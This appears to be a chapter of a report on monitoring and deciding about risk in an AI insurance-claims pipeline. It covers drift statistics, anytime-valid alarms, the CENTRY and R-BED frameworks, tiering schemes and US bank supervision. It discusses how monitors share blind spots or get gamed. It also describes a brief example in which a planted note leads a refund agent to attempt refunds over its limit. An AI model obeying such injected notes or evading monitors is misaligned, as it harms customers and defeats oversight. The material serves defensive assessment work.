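Each indicator in the first table is for a failure the insurer has already thought of. A drift measure is broader, because it compares a system's recent behaviour with its behaviour in a reference period, whatever the reason for the difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If *P* is the share of each action in the reference period, *Q* is its share in a recent window and *M* is the average of the two, then:

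JSD = ½ × sum of *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ × sum of *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no actions in common. Suppose Model B can propose to pay, to refuse or to refer a claim to a person:

| Proposal | Reference (*P*) | This week (*Q*) | Average (*M*) | *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) | *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 70% | 85% | 77.5% | −0.103 | 0.113 |
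| Refuse | 20% | 10% | 15% | 0.083 | −0.058 |
| Refer to a person | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 0.042 | −0.029 |
| Sum | | | | 0.022 | 0.026 |

The divergence is half of 0.022 plus half of 0.026, or 0.024. This is small on a scale from 0 to 1, even though Model B now refuses half as many claims as before, so the insurer has to base the threshold on how much the divergence varies in normal weeks. The threshold also depends on the number of claims in the window. With 200 claims, chance alone produces a divergence above roughly 0.005 one time in 20, so 0.024 is a clear change. With only 20 claims, chance produces a divergence above about 0.05 equally often, so 0.024 would be unremarkable.

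A high divergence may have a harmless cause, such as a storm that brings in many straightforward claims. But the divergence would be zero if Model B began to pay invalid claims and refuse valid ones while the proportions paid and refused stayed the same.

Bhardwaj and colleagues combine the divergence with a measure of broken rules:

drift = 0.6 × (1 − average compliance) + 0.4 × JSD

The drift score is about 0.04 both when a system has 95% compliance and a divergence of 0.024, and when it follows every rule but has a divergence of 0.1. An owner needs to know which has happened, so it is better to report compliance and divergence separately. The preprint defines the score but does not test how well it detects drift in deployed agents.

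### Tests that allow constant checking

A team with a dashboard will check it every day, and repeated checks make ordinary statistical tests unreliable. If the insurer tests each day's data separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 working days is 64%. Similarly, a team that keeps checking for a good result before it launches a system is more likely to get one by chance.

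An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever reaching a false conclusion, however often someone looks. The version that Bhardwaj and colleagues use works like a bet against the claim that the system is unreliable. Suppose the claim is that each task has at most an 80% chance of success, given everything that has happened so far. The bet starts with a stake of 1. After each task, the stake changes by this factor:

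1 + λ × (*y* − 0.8)

Here *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.625, a success multiplies the stake by 1.125 and a failure halves it. If the true success rate is exactly 80%, the average factor is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet makes no money on average. A 1939 theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville implies that such a stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Once the stake reaches 20, the team may certify that the system is more than 80% reliable. This takes 26 successes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about six to the number of successes needed.

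Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their software on 8,000 simulated streams of 500 tasks, with a true success rate of exactly 80%, so that every certificate would be false. They tried six bet sizes, and the highest share of streams that received a certificate was 4.71%, within the 5% limit. This confirms that the program follows the theorem, but it is not evidence about real agents.

The certificate is also permanent. In another check, the software issued one after 14 tasks and kept it in force through 340 consecutive failures. This is mathematically correct, because the certificate refers to the evidence up to the moment of issue, but it means the test cannot detect drift after that.

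The insurer can build an alarm by betting the other way, against the claim that Model D misses at most 40% of planted errors. Suppose each miss multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each catch divides it by 1.5. The stake passes 20 once there have been eight more misses than catches. If the true miss rate is 40%, the chance of the stake ever passing 20 is (⅔)⁸, or 3.9%. If the miss rate has risen to 60%, the stake passes 20 after 40 planted errors on average, which is less than a week's supply.

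After ten good weeks, catches would outnumber misses by about 100. If the reviewer then deteriorated, its new misses would have to offset that surplus before the alarm went off, which would take about 540 more planted errors. The insurer can avoid this delay by starting a new bet each month, but each one has its own chance of a false alarm, so the insurer should expect a false alarm about every two years.

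The planted errors must also vary. If the insurer used the same page every time, a reviewer who misses 40% of errors overall might miss that page every time and set off the alarm after eight attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which all the outcomes in a stream are identical and a false certificate appears half the time instead of 5% of the time. The claim under test must therefore concern each task given the earlier ones, not only the average.

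### Separate beliefs about the sources of risk

An alarm shows that something has changed but not where to look. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a framework that separately estimates the risk from a system's data, hardware and models, and sets a limit for each. It updates all three estimates after every interaction. The monitor uses only the system's inputs and outputs.

In each cycle, the monitor predicts the system's next action and computes a "surprise", the negative natural logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened. It then revises its estimates of the three sources, selects a response and updates its model of the system. The framework treats the risks as changing slowly and the interaction as changing quickly, so one odd exchange need not alter the long-term estimates much.

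Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. It usually gives cautious answers with sources. Asked about combining two drugs, it replies confidently, without a source, that no special monitoring is needed. The monitor had given such an answer a probability of 4%, so the surprise is −ln(0.04) = 3.22, above the threshold of 2.5. The updated estimates look like this:

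| Source of risk | Probability that the risk is elevated | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 97.7% | 30% |
| Hardware | 1.1% | 20% |
| Models | 3.6% | 20% |

The monitor responds by switching off a poorly documented source and requiring two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It predicts the data estimate will fall to about 2%.

Banerjee and Raju invented all these numbers, including the updated beliefs, which they did not calculate from data. Nobody has tested the framework experimentally, so nobody knows whether it would identify the right source. A bad document and a bad model could produce the same confident answer, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which one did. They would train the monitor on past cases in which investigators had established the cause, and collecting those cases would take time.

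Surprise also differs from danger. The monitor cannot determine whether the answer about the two drugs was wrong. When the insurer's pipeline misread the plumber's note, the date it extracted and the payment it proposed were too ordinary to surprise anyone. Banerjee and Raju therefore update the risk estimates after every interaction, not only after surprising ones.

The preprint includes theorems about false alarms and delay. If the estimate of a risk normally varies in a bell curve around a stable level, and the threshold is *k* standard deviations above that level, the false-alarm rate is at most ½e^(−*k*²/2). This upper limit is 6.8% for two standard deviations and 0.6% for three.

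For a lasting increase in risk, the expected delay before the estimate crosses the threshold is at most:

Δ / ((1 − *a*) × γ − 0.8 × σ)

Here Δ is the distance from the estimate's starting point to its new level, and γ is how far the new level lies above the threshold. The share of the previous value that carries over to the next cycle is *a*, and σ measures the random variation in the estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 0, the threshold is 1, the new level is 2, *a* is 0.5 and σ is 0.25. The bound is then 2 / 0.3, or about seven cycles. If the new level is only 1.3, the denominator is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee for this small an increase, although small increases are the ones an early warning most needs to catch.

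The delay theorem assumes that the monitor has accurate information about the new conditions and uses it correctly from the moment they begin. A real monitor would first have to detect the change, so the bound leaves out part of the delay.

Banerjee and Raju propose a sensible way to test the framework. Experimenters would alter one component at a time, such as by degrading the data, and check that the matching estimate rises while the others do not change. They would also measure delays and false alarms, and compare the outcome with no intervention. For the insurer's pipeline, three sources would be too few, because a single estimate for "models" would not separate Model A from Model D. But the framework allows for more components, including human oversight and outside tools.

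### Lead time, missed events and false alarms

An insurer can test whether an indicator predicts false payments by replaying last year's files in an isolated copy of the pipeline and introducing faults one at a time. Suppose it tries 20 faults, such as an outdated policy text or a new version of Model A. The alarm goes off in 15 trials. In 12 it comes before the first false payment, typically by four days, and in three it comes afterwards. Those three alarms are lagging, so they count as failures along with the five trials that had no alarm. The indicator therefore gave a useful warning in 12 of 20 trials, but with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

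Whether four days is enough depends on the required action. The insurer can suspend payments in an hour, but it may need weeks to train a second approver.

Replaying the unaltered files gives the false-alarm rate, which matters more than it may seem when the danger is rare. Suppose dangerous drift occurs on one day in 200, and an alarm detects 90% of those days but also goes off on 2% of normal days. In 2,000 days there are:

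- 10 days with dangerous drift, of which the alarm detects 9
- 1,990 normal days, on about 40 of which the alarm goes off anyway

Only 9 of about 49 alarms (18%) are correct. If the insurer could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, nearly half would be correct.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having. This one would go off about once every six weeks, which is easily manageable if a claims handler only has to spend an hour reading files each time. Suspending all payments each time would be much harder to justify, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. The insurer could use a sensitive alarm to start a quick check, and suspend payments only if the check confirms a problem.

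A second alarm can check the first if it fails independently. Two such alarms with the same error rates would both go off on 81% of drift days but only 0.04% of normal days, so about 91% of joint alarms would be correct. If the two always made the same mistakes, only 18% of joint alarms would be correct, the same as with one alarm.

### Shared weaknesses and moving targets

Monitors that share a model are likely to share mistakes, as pairs of agents running the same model did in the Mistral Small missions. The greater danger is that they all miss the same event. Suppose every monitor built on Model A overlooks the same 10% of faults, and each independently misses 20% of the rest. One monitor misses 28% of faults, three together miss 10.7%, and adding more cannot bring the rate below 10%. Nagaraj and Lee derive a lower limit like this for detection, matching the one they found for losses from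 a shared model. The insurer's best monitors are therefore those that do not depend on Model A, such as a hand-sorted sample or a comparison of two dates in its own records.

People can also make an indicator less reliable by trying to improve their score on it. If the insurer rewards the claims assessment team for a high rate of disagreement between models, the team can change Model D's prompt so that it objects more often, whether or not the date is wrong. If managers judge the approver by minutes per file, she can take longer without reading more. Planted errors are harder to game if nobody can recognise them and the insurer also counts false objections. Even then, the team may tune the reviewer to the kinds of error the insurer usually plants. Auditing a random sample of real payments would show whether the indicator still tracks the real error rate.

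An organisation can also make an indicator look better by changing its threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. By then the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capability. This does not establish why xAI removed them, and a company may have good reasons to revise a draft. But if an organisation records each change to a threshold, with the reason and the person who approved it, others can more easily judge whether the change was justified.

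### Drills

An accurate alarm is useless if nobody acts on it. The insurer can test this by planting enough errors to trigger an alarm on a busy Friday afternoon, without warning the team, and timing the response. The drill shows whether the message reaches someone at work, whether that person has the authority to suspend payments, and whether the claims handlers can take over. If the insurer needs six hours to stop payments and a fault can start causing losses within two hours of the alarm, improving the alarm's accuracy will not make the response fast enough.

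Some drills should break the monitor, because a crashed monitor produces no alarms, and on a dashboard this can look like a week without problems. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore record a third result besides "compliant" and "violating", for actions that the software could not evaluate. Counting those actions as compliant would make the system look safer than the evidence supports. The insurer could treat a rising share of unevaluated files as an alarm.

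Monitoring software can also run normally and give the wrong answer. In an earlier version of their program, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two parts stored the same information under different names. As a result, a rule against exposing personal data worked when the program enforced it but failed when the program measured compliance, which produced two different compliance rates. They also found an error in the formula for a drift measure. Neither fault caused a crash or a warning. Testing a monitor every day on a few cases with known answers takes little effort and can catch such faults.

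### Harm that leaves no time to respond

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot prevent harm that is both immediate and irreversible. In their model, the probability that such harm eventually occurs depends only on the rate of irreversible actions, and it is the same under every monitoring or intervention policy. Only measures taken in advance, such as removing a dangerous capability, can lower that rate.

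Suppose the insurer's pipeline can email documents, and there is a 0.1% chance each month that it sends a customer's medical records to a stranger. Over five years, the chance of at least one such leak is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8%. An alarm that goes off one second after every leak would leave that figure unchanged. Halving the monthly chance would reduce it to about 3%, and removing the pipeline's permission to email medical records would prevent leaks by email.

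The argument depends on assuming that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. For the version in which risks develop over time, Nagaraj and Lee call this assumption "commit-exogeneity", meaning in effect that nothing the monitor does affects when the system commits to the action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the main question is whether the assumption fits a particular action. It does not fit a payment that the bank holds for two days, or an email that waits in an outbox for an hour while a person or a program checks the address.

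The argument also fails when danger grows visibly before the harm occurs. If the share of wrong addresses in draft emails climbs for a week, the insurer can switch off the email tool before anything leaks. A leading indicator is useful in exactly these cases. The argument is strongest for a single action that comes without warning and takes effect at once.

The insurer should therefore find out when its safeguards can take effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish a control that blocks an action before it happens from one that lets the action happen and then withholds the result. Some software for building agents offers only the second kind, even if its makers call it enforcement. On the payment tool, such a control would hide the bank's confirmation from the other components after the 4,200 dollars had left the account.

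## Deciding from several results that are not added up

The insurer now knows what share of wrong dates Model D catches, which assumptions rest on little evidence, and how quickly staff can stop payments. It has to decide from these separate results whether to run the pipeline.

R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), a November 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Srivastava, is the fullest worked proposal for deciding from several results without adding them up. Srivastava reports no empirical validation, and the preprint's one worked example is invented. Nobody has tested any of its seven hypotheses, one of which is that trained reviewers would classify the same evidence in the same way more often than chance. The design is precise, but there is no evidence so far that it leads to better decisions.

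### From claims to a decision

R-BED sorts the questions about a configured system into 13 dimensions in three groups:

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Technical failure | Quality of the data; system design; whether the system meets its stated requirements; fairness; where and for whom it fails; whether a reviewer can reconstruct what it did |
| Deployment controls | What the system has authority to do; whether people can intervene; limits on the size of a failure; detection of harm |
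| Consequences | Added harm per affected case; number of cases; regulatory and reputational effects |

These dimensions are categories for claims and evidence. They are not scored, weighted or multiplied, so a good result on fairness cannot make up for a payment limit that does not work.

Each claim has one of four statuses. Supported means there is enough evidence for the versions, period and conditions tested. Refuted means someone has found a violation, and Unresolved means the evidence is inadequate. Not applicable requires a written reason. For a claim about a rate, the team must set the maximum tolerable rate before the test, and the claim is Supported only if the upper end of the confidence interval is no higher than that maximum. If no trial fails, 29 trials are enough for a maximum of 10%, and 2,995 are enough for 0.1%.

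R-BED also grades the independence of whoever produced the evidence. Level I0 means the team that built or runs the system, and I1 means a separate team under the same management. I2 means an independent function in the same organisation, such as internal audit, and I3 means an outsider with no commercial stake in the result.

A second scale, from L0 to L3, rates how much is known about a safeguard. The insurer's 5,000-dollar limit on unapproved payments is at L0 if it merely exists. It reaches L1 when someone has reviewed the design and confirmed that no model can get around it, and L2 when the payment tool has refused enough forced attempts to exceed it. At L3, an independent party has verified those tests. The two scales are separate because a completely independent auditor may find that a safeguard does not work.

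The decision is one of five "dispositions". Deploy allows the system to operate within stated boundaries, and Restrict allows it only under tight conditions. Escalate passes the decision to a higher authority. Remediate means fixing a problem and retesting before any extension, and Stop withdraws the system. Deploy and Restrict must satisfy eight rules:

1. A named person has authorised operation, and the authorisation has an expiry date.
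2. The authorisation lists what would invalidate it and how the organisation would notice.
3. Deploy is impossible if an important claim is Refuted, or if an absolute prohibition is Refuted or Unresolved.
4. Deploy is impossible while a claim about a high-consequence harm is Unresolved.
5. Restrict states its scope, duration, population and limit on exposure. If a claim about a high-consequence harm is Refuted or Unresolved, a tested control outside the model must also block that path to harm.
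6. A safeguard counts only if there is evidence that it works.
7. For high-consequence harms, some evidence must come from outside the team that built the system, and the person who approves it must be neither its evaluator nor its business owner.
8. The remaining risk appears as an upper limit or as an open admission that nobody can estimate it, never as zero by default.

A harm is high-consequence if it is severe or irreversible, and adding a safeguard does not change that classification. Rules 3 and 4 are gates, because no other result can make up for failing them. Srivastava acknowledges that a record can satisfy all eight rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

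### What a task-success figure misses

Srivastava applies the method to an invented customer-service agent that is allowed to start refunds up to a set limit. An attacker hides instructions in a note that the agent retrieves, and in three of 20 tests the agent then attempts a refund above the limit. Its reply to the customer can still look fine, so someone who marked only the replies could pass the agent on all 20 tests. Srivastava gives no figure for the quality of the replies.

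Srivastava therefore wants testers to examine the whole sequence of actions, including which tools the agent used and whether it obtained approval for anything irreversible. In the example, the team records four claims:

| Claim | First result | After a repair and retest |
|---|---|---|
| A planted note cannot override the refund policy | Refuted: 3 of 20 notes led to a forbidden attempt | Still refuted, but a separate control contains the attempts |
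| A check outside the model stops refunds above the limit | Unresolved: 0 of 25 forced attempts succeeded | Supported: 0 of 60 succeeded |
| No unauthorised refund is ever completed | Unresolved: no data from realistic operation | Unresolved |
| Account data goes only to the customer concerned | – | Supported: 0 of 60 forced attempts succeeded |

All 25 attempts were blocked, but with so few trials the true rate of completed refunds could still be as high as 13.7%, above the team's limit of 10%. The team had also not tested how quickly anyone would notice a forbidden refund. It then added an independent authorisation service, and a reviewer from outside the team ran 60 forced attempts. None succeeded, which lowered the upper bound on that rate to 6.0%.

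At first, the agent may run only in a sandbox. After the retest, it may handle 5% of customer requests for 30 days. The 5% limit only reduces how much harm a failure could do. The two checks outside the model block the forbidden refunds and the leaks.

In the example, Srivastava names the lack of data from realistic operation as the obstacle to full deployment. But under rule 3, the refuted claim about planted notes should also block full deployment unless someone fixes the agent, withdraws the claim or records an exception.

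The result can also depend on the type of confidence interval. The figure of 29 trials uses a one-sided limit, whereas the example uses two-sided intervals, which would require 36 trials for the same 10% limit. A team with 30 clean trials could therefore call its claim either Supported or Unresolved, depending on which type it used. It should decide in advance how to calculate the interval, as well as what threshold to use.

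### Evidence with an expiry date

R-BED includes an Evidence Validity Register, which records the exact models, prompts, tools, permissions and data behind each piece of evidence. Each entry also has an owner, a review date and, optionally, an expiry date. No authorisation may outlast the evidence it depends on.

An entry lists the components that the evidence depends on and how important each one is. When a component changes, the default effect depends on that importance and on the size of the change:

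| Importance of the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone repeats the test, though it can support the existing authorisation until a deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to Unresolved.

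Suppose a vendor releases a major new version of Model D. The insurer's evidence that Model D catches 60% of wrong dates is no longer valid, because it depends on that model. The evidence that the payment tool refuses unapproved payments above 5,000 dollars is still valid, because ordinary software enforces the limit, so the insurer repeats only the date tests.

This saves work only if the entries are accurate. An entry that lists no dependencies triggers a retest after any change larger than a patch, but that rule does not cover an entry that lists four dependencies and omits a fifth. The insurer could compare each entry with its dependency map to find omissions. Someone also has to decide what counts as a minor change, and a vendor's "minor" update could alter how Model A reads handwriting. Many small patches can also add up. Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not model this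 and suggests that each organisation set a cumulative limit.

The refund example only illustrates the rules. Srivastava chose its dependencies to reproduce a results table that already existed, so the example does not test whether the register is practical.

### The expected loss along one path

R-BED does use a number for individual paths from a failure to a harm:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of that harm

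All three factors refer to the same configured system and the same unit, such as one insurance claim. In the insurer's original pipeline, Model A misread a contradictory date in 0.8% of claims, 67.5% of those errors led to a false payment, and the average payment was 2,000 dollars. The expected loss is 0.008 × 0.675 × 2,000, or 10.80 dollars per claim, which matches the annual loss of 108,000 dollars on 10,000 claims.

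Each factor needs its own evidence. The insurer can estimate the first from a sample of ordinary files and the third from its payment records. To estimate the second, it has to cause failures deliberately and count how many get past the safeguards.

The formula does not extend to the whole system. A forger can obtain money without any component failing, so the probability of failure on that path is zero and the formula gives a loss of zero. Srivastava uses separate paths, each with its own formula, for harm from misuse and harm from a system that works as intended. Severity must also be measured in some unit, and R-BED does not convert a loss of privacy into dollars to add it to the loss from false payments.

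Losses from two paths may overlap even when both are measured in dollars, because one false payment can involve both a forged report and a misread date. If the forgery path costs 50,000 dollars a year and the misread-date path costs 108,000, the combined loss is between 108,000 and 158,000 dollars, depending on how many payments involve both.

Because an average can hide a rare disaster, R-BED also requires at least one severe but plausible scenario for every high-consequence harm, such as a shared model failing across all insurance claims in the week after a storm. The claim that the organisation could withstand such a scenario stays Unresolved if nobody has assessed it, however low the expected loss is.

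Subtracting one version's range of losses from another's can misstate the saving when both versions face the same failures. In another invented example, Srivastava assumes that a system without monitoring loses between 1,000 and 12,000 dollars over 100,000 sessions (the original does not name a currency), and that monitoring would prevent between 25% and 58% of this. The loss with monitoring is therefore between 424 and 8,976 dollars. Applying the percentage to the same underlying loss gives a saving between 252 and 6,912 dollars. Subtracting the two ranges instead gives anything from a saving of 11,576 dollars to an extra cost of 7,976, because it combines a low underlying loss for one version with a high one for the other.

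### Tiers, weakest stages and acceptable combinations

Other frameworks combine results but limit how far a good result can offset a bad one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how much authority it has and whether people can undo its actions. Any rating of 3, or full autonomy, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. A system of several agents gets the tier of its riskiest agent.

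Liu and colleagues also compute an average rating, which they say separates low risk from medium. Under their published rules, it cannot do so by itself, because an agent is low-risk only if every rating is 1, and a single 2 makes it medium-risk. The average could matter only in "borderline" cases, which they do not define. In practice, ARC classifies an agent by its worst rating, so an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s is high-risk, while one with twelve 2s is medium-risk.

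The rule can also be too lenient for systems with several agents. It assumes that a system is no more dangerous than its riskiest agent, but two medium-risk agents may together cause a harm that neither could cause alone. An insurer that uses ARC should also rate the pipeline as a whole.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a method for outside assessors. It covers the whole life of a system, from the decision that AI is worth using to monitoring after launch. Assessors grade both the process and its outcomes on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". The system as a whole then receives one of four ratings:

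- The assessors did not have enough access to judge.
- The system falls short of baseline expectations.
- It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
- It follows best practice.

If a system can meet the baseline only when every stage does, its weakest stage limits the overall rating, so excellent monitoring cannot make up for careless data collection. With the separate rating for inadequate access, a company cannot earn a middling grade by withholding documents. The Carnegie Mellon team tried the method on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The team describes the evidence as exploratory.

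Nagaraj and Lee replace the single number with a set. They ask which combinations of safeguards would make a system acceptable, and their risk measure returns all of them:

acceptable combinations = all *m* for which the harm that remains under *m* is within every limit

Here *m* lists the level of each safeguard. In the simulated example, an agent handles customer sessions that can cause financial loss, expose data or break compliance rules. Each kind of harm has its own limit, and the probability of an irreversible catastrophe has a separate limit. The designers can add human review or make actions easier to reverse, and each of these safeguards has a level from 0 to 3.

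About 53% of the combinations are acceptable. All of these have a review level of at least roughly 1, because making other actions more reversible doesn't help with a transfer that nobody can recall. If attacks become 1.5 times as severe, the acceptable share falls to 38%. A single score could show that one combination fails, but the full set of acceptable combinations also shows that no amount of one safeguard can replace the other. The designers can then choose the cheapest acceptable combination.

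Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration. They also assume that strengthening a safeguard never increases harm. An extra reviewer who overwrites correct dates would violate that assumption, and the set could then contain unsafe combinations.

### Two versions of the claims pipeline

These rules can lead to different decisions about the same results. Suppose the insurer is choosing between two versions of its pipeline. Version 1 uses Model D as the reviewer, and a program checks the address on each outgoing document. Version 2 uses Model C, which misses more wrong dates but sends fewer files to the claims handlers. The handlers use the time saved to check the addresses themselves. Without these checks, 40 documents a year would have the wrong address in either version.

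| Result | Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates that the reviewer catches | – | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong addresses that the check catches | – | 70% | 95% |
| False payments a year, in dollars | 100,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Documents sent to the wrong customer a year | 5 | 12 | 2 |

Here is what happens under each rule:

- With the two limits as gates, Version 2 passes and Version 1 fails because it misdirects too many documents.
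- If the insurer rates each version by its weakest safeguard, Version 1 wins by 60% to 30%.
- If one version must be at least as good on both harms and better on one, neither wins, because Version 1 loses less money and Version 2 misdirects fewer documents.
- Under ARC, both versions are high-risk because both can send money.

Rating the weakest safeguard does not measure how much harm gets past it. Model C misses 70% of wrong dates, but the resulting losses are within the insurer's limit. The gates measure the harm, so they are the better basis for this decision, provided the insurer had good reasons for its limits.

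R-BED would be more cautious about Version 2. If Version 2's two misdirected documents come from one year of operation, the true average could plausibly be as high as 6.3 a year, which is above the limit of five. The claim is therefore Unresolved, and because nobody can undo a leak, rule 4 forbids full deployment. A second year with two misdirected documents would lower that figure from 6.3 to 4.6 and support the claim.

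Comparing the versions on every harm also suggests a third option, which is to use Model D and have people check the addresses. If that reduced false payments to 40,000 dollars and misdirected documents to two, it would be better than both Version 1 and Version 2. But it would take more of the claims handlers' time, so the insurer would have to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra wages.

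### How well the objections hold up

A tier is still a coarse score. ARC puts every version of the insurer's pipeline in the top tier, so the tier cannot show whether a new safeguard has helped. But ARC uses tiers mainly to assign controls, and high-risk agents get the strictest ones, such as validation by an outside party. A rough grouping is adequate for deciding how closely to examine a system, but not for choosing between two versions of it. R-BED's dispositions are also coarse. A reader who sees only "Restrict" learns little more than one who sees "medium", and needs the record behind it to know what the restriction is for.

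Thresholds can hide value judgements just as weights do. In their example, Nagaraj and Lee first require that 99% of sessions lose no more than 2,500 dollars each. When they apply the same limit to the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, no combination of the two safeguards is acceptable, so the choice of statistic determines whether the system can run at all. Their limit of one irreversible catastrophe in 1,000 sessions would also permit 1,000 catastrophes a year in a system that runs a million sessions a year, even though the rate looks strict.

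The usual reply is that a threshold is at least visible. Its owner sets it before the test, and others can challenge it. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that the finance department own the limit on losses, the security chief the limit on data exposure, and so on. This makes someone accountable but gives the customers whose letters are misdirected no say in whether the limit is five or 12. A gate with a limit of five also treats five misdirected documents as a pass and six as a failure, although chance could easily explain the difference.

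Some options cannot be ranked, and this happens more often as the number of dimensions grows. If chance decided which of two versions did better on each dimension, one or the other would win on both of two dimensions half the time, on all of five about 6% of the time, and on all of 13 about once in 4,000 comparisons.

A partial ranking can still remove options that are worse in every respect, and it leaves the real trade-off to a person, who must then decide what preventing a misdirected document is worth. Choosing Version 2 costs 30,000 dollars and prevents ten misdirected documents, so a person who chooses it for its results on these two harms values preventing each one at 3,000 dollars or more. The advantage over a general score is that the person sets this value once, for two real options, and can see what the money would achieve.

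An organisation with 200 AI systems cannot examine all of them at once, so it needs to prioritise them. R-BED sorts the paths to harm into four monitoring tiers, using a list of rules based on how severe the harm is, how many cases it could affect, how well tested the controls are, how current the evidence is, and how quickly anyone would notice. The first rule that matches a path determines its tier and is recorded, so a critic can dispute that rule. By default, paths in the top tier get daily checks, monthly retests of their controls and authorisations of at most 90 days. Paths in the lowest tier get monthly checks and annual retests.

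When there is too little money or staff, R-BED funds the highest tier first. Within a tier, it puts the more severe harms first, then those with the widest exposure. It reserves part of the budget for random audits and reports whatever remains unfunded, so nobody can hide the backlog by moving systems to a lower tier.

This is still a single ranking, and it includes a strong value judgement. The organisation always pays for one path in the top tier before any in the second, even if the same money would cover ten second-tier paths. Any remaining tie goes to the item with the earlier identifier, which is arbitrary. Srivastava's hypothesis that the tiers prevent more harm than spreading effort evenly is untested. A ranking is hard to avoid here, but it should affect only how soon an item is reviewed, not what the review concludes.

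### What bank supervisors ask

American bank regulators have issued general guidance on models since 2011. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", but adds that a bank's own risk management should still determine suitable controls for them.

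Under the guidance, banks should assess the risk of their models "both individually and in aggregate". Aggregate risk here means the risk that arises when models interact or depend on the same data, assumptions or methods. The passage gives no formula for adding up risks. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

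Because of the exclusion, the guidance may cover only some components of a system. Suppose a bank ran a pipeline like the insurer's and added a conventional statistical model to detect fraud. The guidance would cover the fraud model but not the language models. It would also not cover a fixed payment limit, because its definition of a model excludes simple rule-based software. The bank could follow the guidance fully without ever examining how the parts work together.

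The OCC has since addressed part of this gap. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not intend it as a compulsory self-assessment. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports that examiners are to adapt their reviews to the importance of each use.

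Examiners had already begun to ask about such systems. In June, people familiar with the examinations said examiners were requesting maps of where banks use AI in higher-risk work and asking about outside vendors, "kill switches" and plans for failures, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports, from anonymous sources, that by October the three agencies were asking what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, and whether banks can trace the agents' decisions and shut the agents down. A bank would need separate evidence to answer each question.

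Supervisors still use overall ratings. The FDIC examines banks' information technology using a rating system it shares with other agencies. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC has asked for comments on whether that system is fair and how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of new technology from properly controlled experiments.
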